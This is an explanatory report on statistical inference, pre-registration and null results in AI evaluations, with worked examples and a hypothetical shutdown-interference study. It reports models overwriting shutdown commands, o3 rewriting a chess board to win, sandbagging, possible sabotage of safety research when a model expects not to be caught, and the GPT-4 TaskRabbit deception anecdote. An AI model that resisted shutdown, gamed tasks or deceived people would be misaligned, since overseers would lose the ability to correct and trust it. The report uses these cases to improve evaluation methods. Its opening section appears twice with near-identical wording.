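# Hypotheses, Pre-registration and Null Results in AI Evaluation Reports

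## Evaluations as experiments: p-values, intervals and effect sizes

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which evaluators give an AI system tasks, or give the system to people who have tasks to do, and score the results. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a new one is safe to release, and governments and outside researchers use them to check those judgements. Most evaluations are scientific experiments, so reports on them can mislead in the same ways as other reports of experiments. Evaluators may present a pattern they noticed in the results as one they had predicted, or fail to detect a difference and conclude that there is none.

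Researchers pre-register a study by putting their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses on a dated record before they know the results. This guards against predictions written after the fact. To avoid wrongly concluding that there is no difference, researchers mostly need to collect enough data and understand what a statistical test can establish.

### What an evaluation compares

A score means little by itself, and most evaluations compare two conditions. Often these are two models run on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer may also test one model with and without a change, such as a new prompt or an added safeguard. An uplift study compares groups of people. For example, one group of novices might attempt a laboratory biology task with help from an AI model while another attempts it without, and the uplift is how much better the assisted group does.

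A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores exactly 60% on those tasks, but the score is almost always meant to indicate how the model would do on the much larger set of tasks the evaluator could have chosen. Another 50 tasks from that set would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and the score as an estimate of the model's average across all of it. Chance affects this estimate through the choice of questions and through the model, which may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In an uplift study, chance also affects who volunteers and which group each person is assigned to.

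Whether to count the choice of questions as noise depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Claims about what a model can do are nearly always about generalized accuracy. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes variation from which questions happened to be chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when it is uncertain which would do better on other similar questions.

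The assumption that questions are drawn at random is an idealisation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their tasks. When a benchmark uses whatever questions were available, the usual formulas still describe the noise that comes from having few questions, but they cannot correct for unrepresentative ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although suitable methods have long existed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, describes every routine in the library as decades old.

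### One gap at two sample sizes

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, solves 30 of 50 tasks and a rival solves 24 of 50. The effect size, the size of the difference, is 12 percentage points. Researchers can also express it as a ratio, with the agent solving 1.25 times as many tasks, or as 0.24 standard deviations, a scale that lets them compare effects across different tests.

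The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the 12-point difference. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if the evaluators repeated the study many times with fresh tasks. When a model solves a share s of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 6.9 points for the agent and 7.1 for the rival. For the difference between two separate samples, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 9.9 points here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about −7 to +31 points.

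The null hypothesis is the hypothesis that a test can reject, here that the two agents would solve equal shares of the whole population of tasks. The observed gap is 1.2 standard errors from zero (12 divided by 9.9). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions held. Here it is about 0.23. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the other assumptions, which cover the conduct of the study as well as the mathematics. One of them is that nobody chose to report this comparison because of its p-value.

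Evaluators usually set a significance threshold, most often 0.05, before they see the data, and call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below it. With a p-value of 0.23, they cannot reject the null hypothesis. The interval includes zero, which leads to the same conclusion. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Position*, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects a difference of zero exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it.

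If each agent attempted 500 tasks, ten times as many, and solved them at the same rates as before, the standard error would be smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| | 50 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 30 and 24 | 300 and 240 |
| Gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −7 to +31 | +6 to +18 |
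| p-value | about 0.23 | about 0.0001 |
| Power, if the true gap is 12 points | 23% | 97% |

The last row needs explaining. A test can go wrong by producing a false positive, a significant result when the agents are really equal, and the 0.05 threshold holds the rate of these to 5%. It can also produce a false negative, a non-significant result when the agents really differ. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. With 50 tasks each, an evaluator would miss a true gap of 12 points about three times in four. (That the power and the p-value both come to 23% in that column is a coincidence.)

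The 500 tasks must all be different. Attempting 50 tasks ten times each also yields 500 scores, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were. Scores on related questions are not independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled once Miller accounted for the grouping.

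Some tasks are hard for every agent. When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can cancel out this shared difficulty by analysing the difference between their scores on each task. If the two agents' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the 50-task comparison would fall from 9.9 points to 7.0, and the interval would narrow to about −2 to +26, which still includes zero.

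All these intervals rest on a normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against for fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations of 100-question tests, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, nominal 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails at the extremes. An agent that solves 50 of 50 tasks gets a standard error of zero, so its interval has no width, while the Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, runs from about 93% to 100%. The problem is smaller near the middle of the scale, where an interval for the 12-point gap built from Wilson intervals runs from −7 to +30.

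The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval from −7 to +31. Across many repetitions, 95% of the intervals it produces would contain the true gap. This does not mean that the true gap has a 95% chance of lying between −7 and +31. To attach a probability to one interval, an evaluator needs a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, which requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the data came in. With a prior that treats every solve rate as equally likely, 30 solved out of 50 gives a 95% credible interval of about 46% to 72% for the agent. Given the model and that prior, the agent's true solve rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

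### What a p-value does not measure

People who use p-values in their work often misread them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies that had tested more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. One study asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability, and only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both questions correctly. The reviewers point out that some of the questionnaires were muddled, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the same mistakes recur over six decades and many countries.

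A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is the most common misreading. The probability that a significant finding is false depends on how often such hypotheses turn out right, and the data from one study do not contain that information. Imagine a developer who tests 1,000 changes to a prompt, of which 100 make a real difference. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of those. At the 0.05 threshold, they also flag 45 of the 900 changes that make no difference. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false positives. With the 23% power of the 50-task comparison, about two thirds of the significant results would be false positives.

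A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. The gap between the agents was 12 points at both sample sizes, but the p-value fell from 0.23 to 0.0001. A one-point gap would also give a p-value of about 0.0001 if each agent attempted some 73,000 tasks. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which carries the American Statistical Association's official guidance, includes this point among its six principles and adds that statistical significance does not measure a result's importance.

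The third mistake is to read p = 0.03 as a 3% chance that a repeat of the study would fail. Greenland and colleagues show that if the true effect equals the observed one, an identical repeat has an even chance of producing a larger p-value, so a result that only just reached 0.05 has an even chance of missing the threshold. Even for the 500-task comparison, about half of all repeats would be non-significant if the true gap were 6 points, the bottom of the interval. Two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, will both reach significance at most 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one will, and a reader who goes by significance alone will mistake this for a contradiction.

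Some statisticians have concluded from all this that researchers should abandon statistical significance. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, trace that campaign and the reply to it, a 2021 statement in which a task force of the same association said that p-values and significance tests remain valid when properly applied and interpreted. The two camps disagree less about reporting. A p-value reported with its effect size and interval is much harder to misread in the ways described above.

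### Three meanings of "null result"

In reports, "null result" can mean that a test was not significant, that the estimate was close to zero, or that the researchers showed the effect to be too small to matter for the decision at hand. This report uses the first meaning, as does most of the literature.

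## Evaluations as experiments: p-values, intervals and effect sizes

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which evaluators give an AI system tasks, or give the system to people who have tasks to do, and score the results. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a new one is safe to release, and governments and outside researchers use them to check those judgements. Most evaluations are scientific experiments, so reports on them can mislead in the same ways as other reports of experiments. Evaluators may notice a pattern in the results and present it as something they predicted, or they may fail to detect a difference and conclude that there is none.

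Researchers pre-register a study by putting their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses on a dated record before they know the results, which guards against predictions written after the fact. To avoid mistakenly concluding that there is "no difference", they mostly need to collect enough data and understand what a statistical test can establish.

### What an evaluation compares

A score means little by itself, so most evaluations compare two conditions. Often these are two models tested on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer may also test one model with and without a change, such as a new prompt or an added safeguard. An uplift study compares groups of people. For example, some novices attempt a laboratory biology task with an AI model's help while others attempt it without, and the uplift is how much better the assisted group does.

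If a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, its score on those tasks is exactly 60%. But the evaluation is meant to measure performance on the much larger set of tasks the evaluator could have chosen, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics on this idea, treating the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and the score as an estimate of the model's average across all of it. Chance affects the estimate through the choice of questions and through the model's answers, since the model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In an uplift study, chance also affects who volunteers and which group each person is assigned to.

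Whether the choice of questions should count as noise depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's benchmark accuracy, its performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from its generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Claims about what a model can do are nearly always about generalized accuracy. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions were selected, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show which would do better on similar questions.

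The assumption that questions are drawn at random is an idealisation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their tasks. When benchmark makers use whatever questions are available, the usual formulas still describe the noise that comes from having few questions, but they cannot correct for unrepresentative ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A lack of methods does not excuse this, since *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, describes every routine in the library as decades old.

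### One gap at two sample sizes

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, solves 30 of 50 tasks and a rival solves 24 of 50. The effect size, which is how large the difference is, is 12 percentage points. Researchers can also express it as a ratio, with the agent solving 1.25 times as many tasks, or as 0.24 standard deviations, a scale that lets them compare effects across different tests.

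The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the 12-point difference. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if the evaluators repeated the study many times with fresh tasks. When a model solves a share s of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 6.9 points for the agent and 7.1 for the rival. For the difference between two separate samples, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 9.9 points here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about −7 to +31 points.

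A significance test checks the data against a null hypothesis, here that the two agents would solve equal shares of the whole population of tasks. The observed gap is 1.2 standard errors from zero (12 divided by 9.9). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions held. Here it is about 0.23. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the other assumptions, which cover the conduct of the study as well as the mathematics. One of them is that nobody picked this comparison for the report because of its p-value.

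Evaluators usually fix a significance threshold before they see the data, most often 0.05, and call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below it. With a p-value of 0.23, they cannot reject the null hypothesis. The interval supports the same conclusion because it includes zero. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Position*, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects a difference of zero exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it.

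If each agent attempted 500 tasks and solved them at the same rates, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because there would be ten times as much data.

| | 50 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 30 and 24 | 300 and 240 |
| Gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −7 to +31 | +6 to +18 |
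| p-value | about 0.23 | about 0.0001 |
| Power, if the true gap is 12 points | 23% | 97% |

The last row needs explaining. A test can go wrong by producing a false positive, a significant result when the agents are really equal, and the 0.05 threshold holds the rate of these to 5%. It can also produce a false negative, a non-significant result when the agents really differ. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. With 50 tasks each, an evaluator would miss a true gap of 12 points about three times in four. (That the power and the p-value both come to 23% in that column is a coincidence.)

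The 500 tasks must all be different. Fifty tasks attempted ten times each also yield 500 scores, but repeated attempts at one task are not independent, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were. Related questions are not independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled once Miller accounted for the grouping by passage.

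When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can analyse the difference between their scores on each task and so cancel out the effect of some tasks being harder for both. If the two agents' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the 50-task comparison would fall from 9.9 points to 7.0, and the interval would narrow to about −2 to +26, which still includes zero.

All these intervals rest on a normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against for fewer than a few hundred tasks. When they simulated tests of 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails completely at the extremes. An agent that solves 50 of 50 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend,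 runs from about 93% to 100%. The approximation is less of a problem nearer the middle of the scale, where an interval for the 12-point gap built from Wilson intervals runs from −7 to +30.

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval from −7 to +31. Across many repetitions, 95% of the intervals it makes would contain the true value, but this does not mean that the true gap has a 95% chance of lying between −7 and +31. To attach a probability to one interval, an evaluator needs a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, which requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the data came in. With a prior that treats every solve rate as equally likely, 30 of 50 gives a 95% credible interval of about 46% to 72% for the agent. Given the model and that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that interval.

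### What a p-value does not measure

People who use p-values in their work often misread them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies that had tested more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. One study asked statisticians and epidemiologists whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. Only 12.5% answered both questions correctly. The reviewers note that some of the questionnaires were muddled, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but the same mistakes recur across six decades and many countries.

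The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot be the probability that it is true, although people very often read it that way. The probability that a significant finding is false depends on how often such hypotheses turn out to be right, which the data from one study do not show. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 changes to a prompt, of which 100 make a real difference. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of those. At the 0.05 threshold, they also flag 45 of the 900 useless changes. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false positives. With the 23% power of the 50-task comparison, about two thirds of the significant results would be false positives.

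A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. The gap between the agents was 12 points at both sample sizes, but the p-value fell from 0.23 to 0.0001. A one-point gap would also give a p-value of about 0.0001 if each agent attempted about 73,000 tasks. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's official guidance, includes this limit among its six principles and adds that statistical significance does not measure a result's importance.

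Greenland and colleagues show that if the true effect equals the one observed, an identical repeat has an even chance of producing a larger p-value. Under that assumption, a result that only just reached 0.05 has an even chance of missing the threshold next time. People are therefore also wrong to read p = 0.03 as a 3% chance that a repeat of the study would fail. Even for the 500-task comparison, if the true gap were 6 points, at the bottom of the interval, about half of repeats would be non-significant. Two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, will both reach significance at most 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one will, and a reader who looks only at significance will wrongly conclude that the two studies contradict each other.

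Some statisticians have concluded from all this that researchers should abandon statistical significance. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, trace that campaign and the response to it. In a 2021 statement, a task force of the same association held that p-values and significance tests remain valid when people apply and interpret them properly. Either way, reporting a p-value with its effect size and interval makes the misreadings above much less likely.

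### Three meanings of "null result"

In the usual technical sense, a null result is one in which the test did not reject the null hypothesis. Some writers also use the phrase for an estimate close to zero, and others use it when they have shown that an effect is negligible. To show that an effect is negligible, they need to set a smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would change a decision, before they see the data. They then need data precise enough to rule out anything larger, usually using an equivalence test.

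Suppose some evaluators decide beforehand that a gap of less than 5 points would not affect their choice between two agents. Here are four results they might get.

| Tasks solved | Gap | 95% interval | Significant? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 24 of 50 | 12 | −7 to +31 | No | No |
| 25 and 25 of 50 | 0 | −20 to +20 | No | No |
| 2,510 and 2,500 of 5,000 | 0.2 | −1.8 to +2.2 | No | Yes |
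| 39,785 and 39,055 of 73,000 | 1.0 | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The tie at 25 of 50 is the easiest result to misread. The data are compatible with a lead of nearly 20 points for either agent, so an estimated difference of zero is not clear evidence that the agents perform equally. With 73,000 tasks, the evaluators have found a statistically significant difference and shown that it is too small to matter.

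*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequences of confusing these meanings. It re-examined 15 effects that a large project to repeat cancer-biology experiments had treated as null results. The project counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat was significant. Pawel and colleagues instead tested whether both studies showed that the effect was within 0.74 standard deviations of zero. Only four pairs passed, even with this generous margin. They chose the margin after the fact, which they admit is contentious, but getting back to 11 would have required a margin above two standard deviations.

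Larger studies can provide stronger evidence that an effect is absent. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found, on average, strong evidence that the treatment had no effect. The strength of that evidence varied considerably, and sample size predicted it better than the p-value, which was not a reliable predictor.

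The way a result is presented also affects how people read it. Lytsy and colleagues describe research on Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

Researchers choose a confirmatory analysis before they see the data and an exploratory one afterwards. The p-values from an exploratory analysis are less trustworthy, even if the arithmetic is identical. Suppose two agents are equally capable, and evaluators who find no overall difference then compare them on 20 separate categories of task. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 0.05 level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the evaluators report only that one agent is better at debugging (p = 0.03) and leave out the other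 19 categories, readers will wrongly conclude that chance was unlikely to produce such a result.

Presenting such a finding as a prediction is called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It need not be dishonest. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points to hindsight bias as one way researchers do it without noticing. The remedy is to test the hypothesis on new data. *Preregistration of exploratory research* (2020) calls it a logical fallacy to generate a hypothesis from a dataset and then test it on the same data. The evaluators who suspect an advantage in debugging can write down that hypothesis and test both agents on fresh debugging tasks.

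Exploratory analysis is still valuable, since most hypotheses worth testing come from somebody noticing something. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020) says that pre-registration aims to make clear which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* (2022) observes that people often equate stating a hypothesis in advance with planning the analysis in advance. An evaluator may sincerely predict that one agent will win and still choose which tasks to exclude after seeing the scores, and that choice is enough to make the p-value unreliable.

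### How medicine and psychology came to pre-registration

Medicine adopted pre-registration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's main outcome in advance, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large American heart-disease trials from before and after that date. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). All 25 later trials were registered before publication.

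Registration began at the dividing line, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of promising new drugs. However, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. This favours registration as the explanation, because without a declared outcome their authors could have presented that benefit as the main result. Uptake was slow. *Registration of published randomized trials* (2018) estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

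Psychology adopted pre-registration in response to a crisis of confidence. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating a set of published psychology studies. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97% of the original results were significant but only 36% of the replications were, and the effects in the replications were about half the original size. Even a well-powered replication of a real effect sometimes misses the significance threshold, so 36% is not the share of findings that were true. The halved effects are harder to dismiss. They are what one would expect if researchers and journals had selected results for significance, because the estimates that clear the threshold are disproportionately those that chance has inflated. The project provided little evidence about null results, because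 only 3% of the original findings were null, according to *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016). Two of those were null again when repeated, and one was significant.

Psychologists responded with public registries and with Registered Reports, a format in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96% of standard psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may use the new format for riskier hypotheses, but that effect would have to be very large to explain the whole 52-point gap.

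Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents now need the same discipline even more than experiments on people do. Recruiting another 50 human participants takes time and money, which limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. Rerunning an experiment on a model with a different prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, and the versions that did not work do not appear in the published paper.

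## Stating the prediction before the evaluation runs

Evaluators usually begin with a loose question, such as "does the model scheme?" or "does it help novices?" (Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.) Neither question has a clear condition for answering no. An evaluator who expects scheming can answer yes from one odd transcript among thousands, and a sceptic can dismiss the same transcript as a fluke. To settle the matter, they need to agree, before either has seen the transcripts, on a prediction that could turn out false.

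### The six parts of a prediction

A falsifiable prediction specifies the quantity to measure, the population of tasks or people, the comparison condition, the direction of the difference, the smallest effect of interest, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The table lists these details for both questions, using plans for two invented studies.

| | "Does the model scheme?" | "Does it help novices?" |
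|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of runs in which the model disables or evades a shutdown script | Share of participants who finish three set laboratory tasks within eight weeks |
| Population | Multi-step software tasks like those customers assign, with 800 drawn at random | Adults with no laboratory training beyond school |
| Comparison condition | Files describe the shutdown as a pause instead of the model's permanent replacement | Internet access without an AI model |
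| Direction | More interference when the model faces replacement | More participants finish with the model |
| Smallest effect of interest | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Result that counts against it | 95% interval for the difference lies wholly below +5 | 95% interval for the difference lies wholly below +5 |

This study narrows the safety question from scheming, which has several components, to whether the model interferes with its own shutdown in order to preserve itself. A high rate of interference would not by itself establish that motive. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that shutdown resistance has at least two explanations. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the researchers may have built a scenario so contrived that it could have pushed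 the model into any behaviour. Varying the threat while holding everything else fixed helps to separate these explanations, because only self-preservation predicts that the rate of interference will change with the threat.

Both versions of the prompt should also state explicitly that the shutdown takes priority over the task. When Palisade Research, a safety research group, gave models maths problems to work through, the models sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined that set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro and traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first.

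Testing only one wording is risky for the same reason. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that resistance varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown, across more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The 800 tasks should therefore use several phrasings and placements.

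The evaluators have not fully defined the quantity until they also fix who or what scores the runs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, re-scored a single set of model answers with differently configured AI judges. The share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, a wider spread than the 5-point effect the evaluators are looking for.

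Suppose the evaluators assign 400 tasks at random to each condition, and the model interferes in 12 of the 400 runs (3%) where the shutdown is only a pause. They have agreed to call the hypothesis supported if the whole interval is above zero and the estimated gap is at least 5 points.

| Interference when facing replacement | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 400 | 1.0 | −1.5 to +3.5 | Counts against |
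| 26 of 400 | 3.5 | +0.6 to +6.4 | Undecided |
| 32 of 400 | 5.0 | +1.9 to +8.1 | Supported |

The middle result is statistically significant but doesn't settle the question, since the true gap could be well under 5 points or somewhat over. The first result counts against the hypothesis only for scenarios like the ones tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers tests for sabotage of safety research, acknowledges that a model might hold back from sabotage unless it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught.

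In the novice study, the main task is to define "help". A model might make novices faster, more confident, or able to do something they otherwise could not, and only the last of these is the quantity in the table. The comparison group gets the internet because novices already have it. If that group had no internet access, the evaluators would credit the model with help that a search engine could have given.

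### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

Evaluators should set the smallest effect of interest by asking whoever will use the result. The answer depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. A company choosing a coding assistant might ignore a 5-point gain, while a government might care a great deal if 5% more novices could produce a virus.

Officials may have some idea what level of risk should worry them but no idea what level of uplift should. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that connects the two. Respondents were given different hypothetical results from a future trial of novices in a laboratory. For each result, they estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.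 The median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

Between the first two figures, each extra percentage point of success corresponds to about 0.02 points of risk. An uplift of 5 points would then correspond to 0.1 points of risk, or one extra chance in a thousand of such an outbreak. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, that is 100 expected deaths. If officials would delay a release over a risk of that size, 5 points is a defensible smallest effect, and the table uses it.

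The calculation is crude. It draws a straight line between medians, and the forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their initial estimates running from 0.005% to 1%. They may also have raised their estimates because a large uplift would indicate capable AI in general, which is different from the risk that one model adds. Even so, a rough figure that others can dispute is better than a round number given without reasoning.

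Evaluators also have to choose a scale. A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but the first doubles the number of successes. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds, the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not. On that scale, the first rise multiplies the odds by 2.1 and the second by 1.2. Points make more sense when harm depends on how many people succeed, and odds when evaluators want to compare influences on behaviours that differ greatly in how common they are.

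The study's budget is a poor basis for choosing which effect size to test for, because a 10-point uplift could still be harmful even if the study only has enough money to detect a 20-point one.

### Writing the conclusion first

Even with all six parts fixed, authors still choose their words after seeing the results, and a failed prediction can become a "promising trend" by the final draft. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tried to prevent this with a table that paired each possible outcome with the sentence to publish. The study asked whether two language models, given the same verbal theory, would write more similar programs if the theory came as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan, including the table, under a timestamp before a public source of random numbers assigned the two formats.

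If the run was valid and every criterion passed, Panossian could publish a prepared statement of the effect and nothing stronger. If the run was valid but any criterion failed, Panossian had to report that the hypothesis was not supported and list each failure with its estimates and exact p-values. If the run broke an integrity or execution rule, Panossian had to report the study as invalid and draw no confirmatory conclusion.

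Panossian published the verdict "not supported" despite one promising result. On a measure of similarity that runs from −2 to 2, the labelled format brought the programs closer by 0.52 (p = 0.001). But the plan required an effect of at least 0.15 under two methods of scoring, and the effect under the second method was 0.07. Across the whole study, 89 of 108 checks failed.

The table worked less well on validity. In the second of the study's two stages, Panossian repeated three runs after a software timeout, breaking the rule that each run should happen once. Under the table, breaking that rule makes a run invalid. Panossian argued that the timeout could not have affected the data and reported the stage as valid. The argument is plausible, but the plan fixed the rules in advance so that nobody would decide afterwards whether a fault was serious enough to invalidate a run. The decision made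 little difference here because neither verdict favoured the hypothesis. A better table would have separated faults that invalidate a run from faults that authors need only disclose.

Requiring all 108 checks to pass was also very strict. If a real effect gave each check a 99% chance of passing, and the checks were independent, all of them would pass only about a third of the time. These checks overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but "not supported" under such a rule is weak evidence that an effect is absent. The table also had no separate row for an effect shown to be small. For the novice study, the evaluators could write this instead:

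| Result | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|
| Interval wholly above zero, estimate at least 5 points | "Access to the model increased the share of novices who finished, by an estimated [x] points." |
| Interval wholly below +5 | "The data are incompatible, at the 95% level, with an increase of 5 points or more." |
| Any other interval | "The trial did not settle whether the model increases success by 5 points or more." |
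| More than a tenth of the comparison group used AI | "The trial was invalid because the comparison group used AI. We draw no conclusion about uplift." |

Each sentence would appear with its estimate and interval. Writing the third sentence in advance is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because authors find that result the hardest to report plainly.

### Ape language and AI scheming

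Much of the research on scheming began without predictions of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers recorded such feats without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, an initially enthusiastic psychologist, then documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

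Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, see the same faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdote, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and language that credits models with intentions. Their example of an anecdote is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model.

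"Lessons from a Chimp" objects that many studies show only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour. Perfection is a poor null hypothesis, because random variation and honest error also produce lapses. One chess study counted unexpected moves as cheating, though they might just have been bad moves. But the paper accepts that study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers had told or trained the models to underperform, so the results fit the hypothesis that models follow instructions.

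They also suggest a control. Many scenarios give a model two conflicting goals under a menacing cover story, and researchers then report that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. An evaluator could keep the conflict but change the story, for instance by telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model pursues the wrong goal just as often, the original result reflects how it handles conflicting instructions and offers no particular evidence of scheming.

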